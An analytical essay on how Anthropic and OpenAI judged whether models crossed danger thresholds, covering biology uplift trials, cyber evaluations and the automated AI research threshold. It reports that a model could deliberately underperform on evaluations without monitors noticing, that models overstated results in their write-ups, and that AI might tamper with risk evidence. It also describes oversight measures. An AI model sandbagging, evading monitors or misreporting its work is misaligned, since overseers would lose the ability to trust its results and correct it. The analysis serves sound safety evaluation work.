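In 2025 Anthropic could not confidently place one of its models below a serious threshold for biological weapons, and in 2026 OpenAI had the same problem with one of its models and cyberattacks. Both companies strengthened their safeguards without waiting for certainty. OpenAI then reached its own conclusion in less than four weeks, while Anthropic was still calling its biology results ambiguous nine months later. Much of the difference comes from the tests, because testers can let a model attack real software on an isolated computer but cannot responsibly let it help someone make a biological weapon.

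### Anthropic's decision in May 2025

Anthropic activated its ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. It did so because of the lower of its two weapons thresholds, which concerns help for people with a basic technical background. Its policy at the time required it to treat a threshold as crossed unless it could argue otherwise. Anthropic could no longer rule this one out, although it had not established that the model could give such help. In February 2026, it wrote that some models had "clearly approached" its thresholds, but that it remained substantially uncertain whether they had passed them.

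Anthropic could be cautious because it had already planned its response. In October 2024, it had described the protections it was building against misuse, including access controls for different groups of users, classifiers that screen requests and answers in real time, slower checks for anything those classifiers miss, and a procedure for responding to new ways around the safeguards. Anthropic later reported that it had introduced the ASL-3 measures on its own and at reasonable cost. If the measures were unnecessary, the company lost some money and probably blocked some legitimate questions.

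On 14 May, Anthropic also changed the security half of the standard by amending a footnote that lists the attackers ASL-3 security does not have to stop. The list had explicitly named only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. The new wording excluded all sophisticated insiders and all insiders whom a state had compromised. Anthropic calls this a minor revision, and it left the capability threshold unchanged. But it made the required security easier to achieve in the same month the company had to achieve it, and even a well-placed threshold offers less protection if the company can change the requirements it triggers.

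### Why the quick biology tests stopped helping

Anthropic uses the phrase "zone of ambiguity" for the range on a difficulty scale where it can't make a good case that a model's risk is low or that it is high. Below this range, the model fails tests that a dangerous model would pass, so the company can argue that the risk is low. Above it, the model has done something so close to the threatened harm that the company can argue the risk is high.

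By early 2026, Anthropic's models passed most of the quick tests, whose hardest questions were still below the threshold. Grading the questions more finely would not have helped, because the tests needed harder tasks. In biology, those would probably involve practical laboratory work, which takes months to study.

Biology therefore had a coarse scale in the worst place, with no step near the threshold, where a decision would depend on it.

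Anthropic had also hoped that its thresholds would mark moments when it could take evidence of danger to governments and other developers and persuade them to act. A finding of "we can't rule it out" is enough for a company that has promised to act when in doubt, but it is much less persuasive to a rival or a legislator who has made no such promise. Anthropic acknowledges that its internal uncertainty made a weak case for action across the industry.

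A sceptic could take the same ambiguity as a sign that the company raised the alarm too early, and the quick tests can't rule that out either.

### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

A trial with people working in a physical laboratory tests the threshold much more directly. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 novices to work with or without help from AI models. The help made no significant difference to whether they completed a core set of biology tasks.

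The result is relevant to Anthropic's lower threshold because the participants resembled the people that threshold describes. It has little relevance to the higher threshold, which concerns organised programmes and trained teams rather than beginners. Even for the lower threshold, laboratory work is only part of what an attacker would have to do.

"Significant" has two meanings here. Anthropic's threshold refers to a model that significantly helps someone, which is a judgement about how much the help matters. A trial's result is statistically significant if chance alone would rarely produce a difference at least that large. A trial of this size could therefore miss help that matters. Suppose half of the 153 people had a model, and 20% of the others completed some task. The trial would have about an 80% chance of finding a significant difference if the model raised that rate to 40%, but about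 a 30% chance if the model raised it to 30%. Anthropic's policy leaves open whether a rise from 20% to 30% would count as significant help.

The trial is still some of the best evidence about how far the quick tests fall below the threshold. Given what a mid-2025 model knew, Anthropic could not rule out that it could give dangerous help, yet novices with models from that period did not clearly do better in the lab. Knowledge good enough to pass a written test apparently doesn't translate easily into practical success for a beginner. The result makes very large benefits from those models less likely, but it can't exclude moderate ones.

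The trial tested models from mid-2025, which were already old when the results appeared in February 2026, the month Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6. The null result gives some reassurance about the decision of May 2025. But a company relying on it to decide about a 2026 model would have to argue that the newer model was no more helpful to novices than those tested, which is what it wanted the trial to establish.

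### The threshold for novel weapons

As models improved, attention moved to Anthropic's higher threshold. In May 2026, the company redefined that threshold to follow the threat more closely, and it now depends on whether a model can substitute for extremely rare specialists. By autumn, Anthropic was treating Claude Opus 5.5 as having reached the lower threshold. In November, it judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the higher one.

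Zvi Mowshowitz, a commentator on AI, agreed with that judgement in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), but doubted that tests of this kind would reveal a sudden jump in capability before it happened. His doubt is reasonable, because if one weak stage is holding a project back, scores for the other stages don't show that a model is about to make the whole project feasible. Even a score for the weak stage would help only if the evaluators had known beforehand which stage was weak, and that is hard to know when the threshold concerns weapons nobody has made.

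A finer scale would help with this problem if it graded each stage separately and in terms of the specialist's work. For example, testers could record which parts of a harmless design project a team completed without the specialist and which parts failed. A verdict of "not crossed" doesn't show whether one stage is missing or all of them.

### From 27% to 76% in three months

OpenAI's models improved quickly on a cybersecurity capture-the-flag exercise, though the score meant little by itself. GPT-5 scored 27% in August 2025, and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% in November, according to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says*. In December, OpenAI announced that it would plan and evaluate as though each new model could reach the High level. It deployed the first model it treated as High in February 2026.

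Nobody could have derived that date from the two percentages. A model that scores 76% may have solved all the easy challenges and none of the hard ones, or it may have solved some at every level. The challenges were also self-contained puzzles, while OpenAI's High level refers to automating whole operations against reasonably hardened targets or removing some other obstacle to large-scale attacks.

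Fouad Matin of OpenAI told Axios that the main factor in the increase was the model's ability to work for long periods, which makes brute-force attacks possible. He added that a defended environment would catch such attacks "pretty easily". If he was right, much of the 49-point gain came from persistence, which helps more in a puzzle with no defenders than in an attack on a defended company.

The scores were a useful warning that capability was rising fast and that models would soon score too high on this exercise for it to measure further gains. OpenAI sensibly prepared for the next level before any model had reached it, and a coarse measure was good enough for that decision.

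### How OpenAI came to rate Astra Critical

OpenAI needed better evidence for its next decision, which was whether Astra met the Critical threshold. It had placed the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, at High. On 7 August 2026, it announced that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra. It had reached that conclusion the night before, based on several days of internal evaluations and on expert assessments. On 1 September, it announced that Astra met the Critical threshold and described some of the tests behind that finding.

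One was ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can turn known flaws into working exploits. Astra scored 100%. OpenAI was concerned that the model might have been trained on the answers, a problem called contamination, so it built a second version from 20 serious browser flaws that had only recently become public. Astra scored 39% on that version, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*.

The large difference may mean that Astra had memorised the older answers, but the newer flaws may also be harder to exploit. There are only 20 of them, so the 39% has a margin of error of up to about 21 percentage points either way. Even so, the second score shows that the first could no longer measure progress. From the public version alone, OpenAI would have known that Astra was at the top of the scale, but not what level of ability that represented.

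Neither version was designed to test the ability described in the first part of the Critical definition, since the testers supplied flaws that people had already found. However, Astra went beyond the task by finding and using two unknown flaws. Specialists then tested it against a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. OpenAI reports that Astra found new flaws in both and combined them into working attacks, including one that broke out of the browser's protective barrier and another that gave an ordinary user full control of the operating system.

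These results are more informative than any percentage, because the targets are real products that skilled people have tried to secure. A reader can understand what the model achieved without knowing how OpenAI graded the task. But these are successes on two targets, and they don't show how often the model failed on others.

### What the labels missed

Irregular, an outside evaluator, tested Astra partly on FrontierCyber, a set of 226 challenges. The challenges use current software and hardware with no planted flaws, and they fall into four bands of predicted difficulty. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* gives the success rates in the table.

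| Band | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

Astra did better on the hard challenges than on the medium ones, and Sol did slightly better at each step from easy to hard. Chance may explain some of this. With 50 challenges in each band, for example, a nine-point gap between medium and hard would not be surprising. Also, when a challenge requires a new discovery, its difficulty label is only a forecast of how hard it will be.

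The bands also fail to show the most important difference between the two models, which is that OpenAI rated one High and the other Critical. With a 10% success cut-off, both Sol and Astra reach the hard band and neither reaches the elite one, so they have the same capability level. With a 50% cut-off, Astra is at the easy level and Sol is below the scale. The total number of challenges solved, 86 for Astra and 34 for Sol, shows the improvement much better than the labels do, but it doesn't correspond to either of OpenAI's levels.

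Irregular concluded that Astra could pose a meaningful risk to real systems, but that the abilities it saw did not extend to successful attacks on "fully hardened targets". OpenAI had reported successful attacks on a hardened browser and operating system. Both statements can be true if the companies mean different levels of protection by "hardened", which neither announcement defines. In that case, the rating depends heavily on how the word is defined.

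Astra's failures on the elite challenges also call for some caution, because the model, when instructed to underperform in evaluations, could do so without OpenAI's monitors noticing. OpenAI found this in tests designed to provoke evasion, and it considers Astra better behaved overall than Sol. Still, the finding weakens any future argument that a model is below a threshold because it failed a test, though it doesn't affect the case for the Critical rating, which rests on successes.

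### A ladder of simulated networks

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) approaches difficulty differently, by building simulated networks, called cyber ranges, in which a model has to carry out a whole attack by itself. AISI describes its earlier ranges as expert-built sequences of attack steps, without the active defenders or the penalties for triggering alerts that an attacker would face in a well-protected organisation.

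| Range | Target | Results |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | A small, weakly defended company network with a planted route | Claude Mythos Preview: 3 of 10 attempts, then 6 of 10 for a newer version |
| Cooling Tower | An industrial control system | Newer version of Mythos Preview: 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | A hardened company network with no planted route | GPT-5.6 Sol: no successes; GPT-6 Astra: 11 of 11 completed runs; GPT-6.2 Astra: 12 of 12 |

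The Last Ones has 32 steps, so testers can measure progress before any model finishes. AISI found that Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, completed an average of 22 steps and Claude Opus 4.6, the next best, completed 16. The article *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 also finished the range in 3 of 10 attempts, and that the newer version of Mythos Preview was the first model to complete Cooling Tower.

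This scale is usefully concrete because each range describes a target that a policy could name. A decision maker who learns that a model can take over a weakly defended company network but not a hardened one needs less explanation than one who is given a result of "medium" or "76%".

The gaps in difficulty between the ranges are still unknown. AISI considers Zero Energy significantly harder than The Last Ones but can't quantify the difference, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). The two ranges differ both in their defences and in whether a planted route exists, so nobody can tell which change made Zero Energy harder, or by how much. Cooling Tower is a different kind of system and may not belong on the same difficulty scale. For narrower tasks, AISI uses expert working time, which gives a continuous scale, though AISI calls such measures inexact predictors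 of what a model can do.

The ladder also has too few steps. AISI spent five months on Zero Energy and, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it. Two models solved it the first time AISI used it. Sol never succeeded and the Astra models always did, so no tested model fell in the middle range, where success rates are most informative about capability. AISI can place both Astra models above this step but can't tell how far above. GPT-6.2 Astra was faster and cheaper than its predecessor, which suggests it is more capable, but both had the same success rate.

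### The conditions of the December result

AISI published the Zero Energy results on 1 December 2026 in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). The models had to gain administrative control of a fictional company's research systems without help. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, while GPT-6 Astra's took 42.6 hours and cost $429, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026). The widely reported time of 5 hours 18 minutes came from GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run, which cost about $50.

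AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards. That was the right choice for measuring capability, but the success rate therefore doesn't show what an ordinary customer could do with the public version.

Several other conditions made the attack easier than one on a well-run company. The network's computers ran automated protection, but no security team was watching or responding. One Windows security feature was off because it worked badly in the simulation, and the systems lacked the latest updates. The network was small, with no cloud services or real users. Thesis9 points out that a small network offers fewer ways in but is also simpler to explore.

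Zero Energy left out human defenders, which matters more in light of Irregular's results. Astra's average success on Irregular's evasion tasks was 52%, compared with 51% for Sol, although it improved on almost everything else. The difference between Astra and Sol might therefore be much less clear on a range with an active security team.

A misconfigured router let the models reach protected internal services without first breaking into the outward-facing machines. The models still had no login details, but AISI treats the runs as starting from "assumed compromise", as if an attacker already had a foothold. The models therefore solved an easier range than the one AISI meant to build.

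AISI nevertheless calls the findings "a floor, not a ceiling", since better tools, larger budgets or a human partner could improve the models' performance. That is reasonable for attacks that begin inside a similar network, but the findings don't show that the models could have got in from outside, because the test no longer required them to. AISI plans to test the two starting positions separately in the next version, which would split one step of the difficulty scale into two.

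Repeating the runs doesn't resolve any of this. With 12 successes in 12 attempts, the 95% interval for GPT-6.2 Astra's success rate runs from about 74% to 100%, which is strong evidence that it can reliably defeat this network. All 12 attempts faced the same defences and the same configuration error, so they provide much less evidence about other networks.

### How well the evidence fits the Critical definition

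Under OpenAI's definition, a model can reach the Critical level in two ways, through unknown software flaws or through novel attacks. The table lists the evidence on each part of the definition.

| Part of the definition | Evidence for it | What it leaves to judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Finds unknown flaws and writes working exploits | Successes in tests by OpenAI and Irregular | Very little |
| Flaws of all severity levels | Mostly serious flaws, and one that let a phone app alter messages it should only have been able to read | Whether the phrase requires a separate test of minor flaws |
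| Many hardened, real-world critical systems | A hardened browser and operating system, and other widely used software | How many systems are "many", and how well protected they must be |
| No human intervention | AISI's unaided runs, though on a simulated network | How much the specialists guided Astra in OpenAI's own assessments |
| A novel strategy, from start to finish | Original security research in Zero Energy, with no planted route | What counts as novel, and whether an attack can start from a foothold |
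| Hardened targets | A network that follows many standard defensive practices | Whether a target without active defenders is hardened |
| Only a high-level goal | AISI gave the models an objective and nothing else | Very little |

OpenAI's plain-language explanation of the rating mostly follows the first route, but in weaker terms. It describes a model that can exploit unknown flaws in many "well-protected systems" without a person "guiding each step", whereas the definition requires hardened critical systems and no human intervention. A person who chose the target and rescued the model when it got stuck would be intervening, even without guiding each step. OpenAI may have meant only to simplify the wording, but the evidence it published fits the explanation better than the definition.

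AISI's result mainly supports the second route. Thesis9 reports that AISI considers the models able to devise and carry out a new attack on a hardened target, from start to finish, given only a high-level goal. The models formed hypotheses, designed experiments and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its earlier ranges, and this is good evidence of novelty. The claim that they can do this from start to finish is harder to justify, because they began with access that an outside attacker would have had to gain. OpenAI's definition doesn't state where an attack begins, so the result could meet it on a lenient reading but not on a strict one.

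Since either route is sufficient, a model can be rated Critical without meeting every row of the table. The evidence for Astra's rating is strong on the parts of the definition about how a model works and weaker on those about its targets. Few people who accept that Astra found new flaws in a hardened operating system and took over a hardened network unaided would feel safe treating it as High, but they could still disagree about whether it met the Critical definition as written.

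The timing also limits what AISI's result can justify. OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra Critical three months before AISI published, so for that model, at least, the published result was a later outside check on a decision OpenAI had made with other evidence. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November. OpenAI rated that model Critical in a system card dated 17 November.

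"Many" is the least settled word in the definition. Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre told organisations not to treat the Zero Energy result as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened network. Help Net Security reports that he also thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some share of British company networks unaided, given the security practices his agency commonly encounters. To estimate that share, testers would need a varied set of networks with known defences, and a few runs on each would improve the estimate more than another dozen on Zero Energy.

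## Automated AI research: a threshold that was hard to measure

Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research depends mainly on how fast the whole company is improving its models, so testers cannot observe it as directly as they can observe a model breaking into a hardened network in a cybersecurity test. Anthropic introduced the threshold in October 2024, had reworded it four times by July 2026, and announced in November 2026 that it had met the threshold.

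### From a junior researcher to the pace of progress

Anthropic added the threshold because AI that speeds up AI research could bring advances faster than anyone can evaluate their risks. The table traces the threshold's wording through Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.1* (2025) to *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the version now in force.

| Date | What would cross the threshold |
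|---|---|
| October 2024 | Fully automating entry-level AI research, or dramatically accelerating the growth of effective compute |
| March 2025 | Two separate levels: AI R&D-4 for the entry-level researcher, and AI R&D-5 for the acceleration, meaning two average years of growth in one |
| February 2026 | Compressing two years of progress at the 2018–2024 rate into one |
| April 2026 | The same doubling, with a clarification that it concerns AI capabilities and not researchers' productivity |
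| July 2026 | A doubling compared with earlier progress; AI that only keeps progress from slowing down doesn't count |

The lower level of March 2025 was based on an entry-level Anthropic researcher who works entirely remotely. Evaluators could in principle have given a model that researcher's assignments and compared the results. A model that crossed this level needed ASL-3 security and a written case that Anthropic had dealt with the risks of models pursuing goals their developers didn't intend. The upper level required at least ASL-4 security.

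Anthropic had been able to rule out both levels quickly if a model failed at software tasks of two to eight hours, but this check stopped working once models could do such tasks. Claude Opus 4.6, with a 50% time horizon of about 12 hours, was probably already too capable for it. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic determined that Opus 4.6 had not crossed the lower level, but admitted that ruling it out took assessments "more subjective than we would like". Rather than rely on these assessments alone, it also published a report on the risk that Opus 4.6 might carry out sabotage. The report is close to the written case Anthropic would have had to write if the model had crossed that level.

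Two weeks later Anthropic rewrote the whole policy. The current version has no threshold for an entry-level researcher. Its threshold is met if models could replace Anthropic's entire research staff, or if the pace of AI progress has doubled. A model that did all the work of junior researchers but none of the work of senior ones would have crossed the 2025 threshold but might not cross the current one.

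Readers of the February text noticed that "doubling the rate of progress" could mean either faster-improving models or more productive researchers. Anthropic chose the first meaning in April. It described the April changes as mostly clarifications but acknowledged that its revision of this threshold was partly substantive.

The July change dealt with a harder case. Suppose good ideas are getting scarcer, so that progress would fall to half its old rate without AI tools but stays at the old rate with them. AI has then made progress twice as fast as it would have been, but the models are improving no faster than before. Anthropic decided that this would not cross the threshold, because the trend might continue instead of accelerating. It wants the threshold to mark the start of dramatic recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI that speeds up the research further. It concedes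 that this "has proven difficult to operationalize".

That aim is defensible, but it has a drawback. In the invented case, the company would already depend on AI for half of its progress. If the supply of ideas then recovered, the pace could double with no further improvement in the tools, and a threshold that ignored this dependence would have given no warning.

### Squaring a year's progress

Under the July text, Anthropic considers the threshold met if it determines that either of two conditions holds. The first is that its models could fully replace its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, meaning within a factor of five. The second is "dramatic acceleration", which requires Anthropic to observe or expect a doubling in the rate of progress in overall AI capabilities. The baselines for this doubling are the rate Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI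 and the fastest progress it saw over at least three model generations before AI made a significant contribution. Automation must also plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

Doubling the rate means squaring the year's growth factor. In Anthropic's example, a normal year brings three times as much computing power and makes training three times as efficient, for a ninefold increase in effective compute. A year at double that rate must match two normal years, which bring 9 × 9, or about 81-fold growth. An 18-fold increase in a year would be only about 1.3 times the normal rate.

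More generally, if a normal year multiplies effective compute by g, a year at r times the normal rate multiplies it by g^r. With g = 9:

| Pace compared with normal | Growth in one year |
|---|---|
| 1 | 9-fold |
| 1.5 | 27-fold |
| 1.9 | 65-fold |
| 2 | 81-fold |
| 2.8 | 470-fold |

Squaring also magnifies any error in the baseline. In 2025, Anthropic estimated that effective compute had grown about 35-fold a year between 2018 and 2024, which put the threshold at roughly 1,000-fold. It got the 35 by multiplying 4.2 for computing power, 2.8 for better algorithms and 3 for improvements made after training, and the 3 was an informal estimate. The threshold would fall to about 550-fold if the true figure were 2 and rise to about 2,200-fold if it were 4.

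AI can make researchers much more productive at some tasks without doubling the pace of research, because other tasks still take as long. In a hypothetical ten-week project, researchers spend four weeks writing code, four waiting for experiments to run and two deciding what to try next. If AI makes the coding eight times as fast, it takes half a week and the project takes six and a half, so the team completes projects about 1.5 times as fast. Even if the coding took no time, the team would complete projects only about 1.7 times as fast.

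### Tests made of research tasks

Anthropic's CoBench tests models on AI research tasks. The reported scores are 50.3% for Claude Mythos 5 and 62.8% for an unreleased model, against a mark of 85%. On these figures neither model is close, though two more gains of the same size would take a later model past the mark.

The meaning of a pass depends on why 85% was chosen. To connect a pass with the policy, an evaluator would have to explain why the pace of progress should double when models reach 85% and not 60% or 95%. The ten-week project suggests that this is hard to do. A model could go from 60% to 100% on the coding part and barely change the pace, because coding would already take up little of the schedule.

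Epoch AI's *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (7 October 2026) tested models on a much more demanding task, inventing a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. The models' write-ups overstated their results. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they already knew of the human method.

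This is good evidence that the first two models could not replace a leading researcher on that problem, but the standard is severe. The human method attracted attention because it worked well, and many other researchers who tried to improve training that year presumably failed. A fairer test would give a group of human researchers the same problem and budget, then compare the models with the full range of their results.

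The test is also much more relevant to the first condition in Anthropic's policy than to the second. A model that can't invent a new method may still speed up the people who can, by writing their code and running many small experiments. Rodriguez reports in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that one Anthropic researcher told METR the company was finding promising directions because people could give Claude ten ideas and see which ones worked. When trying an idea takes so little effort, a model with a low success rate can still be very useful.

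### How much of the work AI does

Evaluators can also record what AI does in the company's real research instead of using invented tasks. Anthropic's R&D Automation Index has six levels, from AL0 to AL5, and a reported 26% of the work was at AL4 in August 2026. This is consistent with Rodriguez's account that Claude did almost none of Anthropic's research work from start to finish early in the year and about a quarter of it by August, with people still supervising.

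The index is a concrete scale, and it measures something much closer to the threshold than a set of test problems does. But the share of work AI does doesn't determine how much faster research progresses. If the 26% is a share of working time, the AI needs no supervision, and people spend the time they save on the rest of the work, output would rise by about 35% (1 / 0.74). Supervision would lower that figure, and AI help with the other 74% would raise it, possibly by a lot. The effect on progress also depends on which tasks AI takes over. Routine checks would matter less than a step that delays every project.

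The trend in the index may be a more useful warning than its level. Benjamin Todd, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter thezvi, extrapolated Anthropic's data and concluded that Claude could be leading the company's research by mid-2027 and close to fully automating it by the end of that year. His extrapolation assumes that the last parts of the job are no harder to automate than the first, which is doubtful for work such as choosing what to study.

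Code output is easier to measure but less informative. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's staff merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, calculates that under standard economic assumptions, and if each line is worth as much as before, coding agents alone must have more than doubled a researcher's effective output. Others at METR disagree. AI-written code may be longer than necessary, and people may build things they once considered not worth the effort. Even if Kwa is right, his result concerns researchers' output, which Anthropic ruled out in April as the meaning of its threshold.

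Staff surveys produce the largest estimates. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, Anthropic employees using the company's best internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive, double what they had reported for Mythos 5 a few months earlier. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR considered the polls very weak evidence because people answered informally on Slack and with little effort.

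A 12-fold gain in productivity is compatible with a doubled pace, though. If the pace rises as a power of productivity, the exponent is about 0.28 (12^0.28 ≈ 2), and doubling productivity would raise the pace by only about 21%. A company that used the survey to measure pace would therefore have announced a doubling long before it happened.

In a review of the February edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), METR (2026) had already concluded in May that the report didn't adequately support its claim about automated research. METR objected to the small sample in Anthropic's survey of model use, the coarse questions and how Anthropic had framed them. It also thought the argument overlooked the possibility of AI substantially accelerating research before fully automating it. According to METR's later account, such acceleration was happening by the autumn.

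### An estimate of 1.9 and a threshold of 2

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) addresses the pace of progress directly. From 12 August to 29 October, METR studied Anthropic's internal data, including computing budgets, staff numbers, surveys and scores for unreleased models, and interviewed about 15 employees. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR accepts no payment for its evaluations, although AI companies give it free access to their models.

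The main published figure comes from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models had risen at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. In the ninefold example, that interval corresponds to yearly increases of between 27-fold and 470-fold.

The interval contains the threshold of 2, so the data can't show which side Anthropic was on. If we assume a roughly lognormal distribution with a median of 1.9, there is about a 40% chance that the true figure was 2 or more, and this accounts only for statistical uncertainty. METR judged overall that the pace had about doubled on well-specified tasks, but it would not have been surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3.

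The estimate depends heavily on a few models. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5, six weeks earlier, gave a speed-up of at least 1.5, and the card for Haiku 5.5 gave 1.7. METR's figure was higher because it included models that Anthropic had not yet released, three of which finished training between July and October. Public models alone would have provided weaker evidence that progress had accelerated at all.

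The philosopher Toby Ord objects that Mythos came from a much larger training run, and that such runs tend to bring a one-off jump. Allowing for this jump, he estimates a speed-up of about 1.4 times. Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, replies that the index was not METR's main reason for its conclusion, only the part Anthropic allowed it to publish. Rodriguez, who reports both views, adds that METR repeated the analysis with different statistical methods, benchmarks and sets of models, and that nearly every version showed progress about twice as fast. Those checks make a statistical accident less likely, but they don't fully answer Ord, because the different versions could all reflect the same jump.

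METR itself raises other doubts. Anthropic's policy refers to overall capabilities, but the index covers tasks that are easy to mark and may exaggerate the improvement in messier work. Progress between 2023 and 2025 may also have been unusually slow, whereas the policy compares the present pace with the fastest sustained rate before AI made a significant contribution. If that rate was 20% above the one METR used, the ratio falls from 1.9 to about 1.6. Anthropic's acceleration also looks smaller when measured against other companies' models, perhaps because Anthropic was catching up with them.

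The policy also requires automation to be a plausible cause. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the acceleration, and estimated, with a lot of uncertainty, that AI accounted for about 80% of it. For the 1.9 figure, that would mean AI had added about 0.7 to the pace and other causes about 0.2. The policy requires only a substantial contribution, so the evidence on causation is much stronger, relative to what the policy requires, than the evidence on the doubling.

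The last part concerned the likelihood of even greater acceleration. METR found no significant bottleneck that would stop progress over the next 12 months, but it wasn't confident, because its view of the possible bottlenecks had changed several times as it learned more.

Outsiders have to take much of the assessment on trust. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative, because it said the evidence could help other developers go faster. METR adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check but defended them as the right choice. His reason is serious, since publishing ways to speed up progress would increase the danger that the threshold exists to detect. But without the redacted evidence, the public can't settle the disagreement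 between Ord and Shlegeris.

### How Anthropic reached its decision

The August edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) came out before METR's assessment. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reports that Claude was by then writing a "large majority" of the code that Anthropic added to its products. The public version of the *Risk Report* described the speed-up from AI as large but still less than double.

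The private version was less definite. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the central estimate there was just below 2, and that Anthropic thought this estimate more likely too high than too low but still considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded 2. METR calculated from the private version's numbers that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have informed readers better than "less than two".

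METR was right about this, because no measurement of this kind can distinguish 1.97 from 2, and a reader who sees "less than 2" might imagine 1.2. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. It also found that the public report understated the acceleration overall.

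The burden of proof had also changed. Anthropic's 2025 policy required it to show that a model was far enough below a threshold, which it could hardly have done with an estimate of 1.97. Under the 2026 policy, the threshold is met if Anthropic determines that it is, so an inconclusive result does not change the company's obligations. The evidence in August would have required action under the old policy but did not under the new one.

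METR published both of its documents on 5 November. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but described the assessment as her colleagues' work, concluded from their report and Anthropic's policy that the company seemed to have already crossed the threshold. The same day, McCandlish promised that Anthropic would publish, in the coming weeks, its own analysis of its progress, including where it stood under the policy (quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026).

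On 10 November, in an amended filing for its planned stock market listing, Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold. It said it based this conclusion on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models.

The policy lets Anthropic base the decision on a forecast, since the company may "observe or expect" a doubling. Using a forecast also made the dispute over 1.9 and 2 much less important. If the pace is already close to double and AI does more of the work each month, the company needs to expect only a small further increase. A threshold meant as a warning ought to work this way. But a forecast about unreleased models is even harder for outsiders to check than a measurement, and Anthropic could have made a similar forecast in August.

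### What the policy required next

Crossing the threshold does not oblige Anthropic to stop training. Anthropic plans the following measures for it:

- ambitious research projects on security against the world's best-resourced attackers
- logs of all critical AI development work, with AI searching them for security threats and suspicious behaviour by people or models
- systematic checks of Claude's behaviour, including tests of whether those checks would catch a model with hidden problems
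- an internal team that finds ways round the safeguards better than all the participants in its public reward programme combined
- Risk Reports that cover progress on all of this, with at least one outside reviewer

Some of this was under way before November, as Anthropic had launched the security projects by April 2026. According to Rodriguez, Anthropic announced no new measures in the filing and wrote only that it was evaluating the implications.

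Anthropic's recommendations for the whole industry are much stricter. A developer at this threshold should be able to argue that neither states nor its own staff, including the chief executive, could steal or misuse its models to cause a catastrophe. It should also consider that AI systems may have tampered with the evidence, since by then they may be doing much of the research behind the risk assessment. This concern extends to measures such as the R&D Automation Index if AI systems help compile them.

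Anthropic's reliance on a forecast makes it unclear which models some of the policy covers. Several commitments, including compulsory outside review of heavily redacted Risk Reports, apply to "highly capable" models, and a model is highly capable if Anthropic concludes that it crosses this threshold. But Anthropic decided in November that its expected pace had crossed the threshold, and explicitly did not base this on current models. On a strict reading, no existing model is highly capable yet, though a more natural reading would include the models that produce the acceleration. Anthropic will have to choose a reading by February 2027, when the next Risk Report is due under the policy's six-month deadline.

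### OpenAI's higher multiple

OpenAI's two levels for self-improvement correspond to the two meanings that Anthropic separated in April. The High level concerns productivity, since it likens a model to an assistant for every researcher, and the Critical level concerns the pace of progress, since a company can reach it by sustaining five times the 2024 pace.

A company could therefore double its pace, meet Anthropic's threshold and remain far below OpenAI's Critical level. In the ninefold example, a year at five times the normal rate would bring growth of about 59,000-fold, compared with 81-fold at twice the rate. OpenAI also requires the faster pace to last for months, so a forecast would not be enough. That makes a false alarm unlikely, but the fastest progress would already have happened by the time the company could declare the level reached. OpenAI's other route to Critical, a superhuman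 research agent, might give earlier warning.

The research data OpenAI has published are task success rates, which can't be converted into a multiple of the 2024 pace. The Indian Express reports that the company also says it is "making strong progress" towards an AI researcher by March 2028. That target is closer to the agent route than to the fivefold pace.

### The same model at two companies

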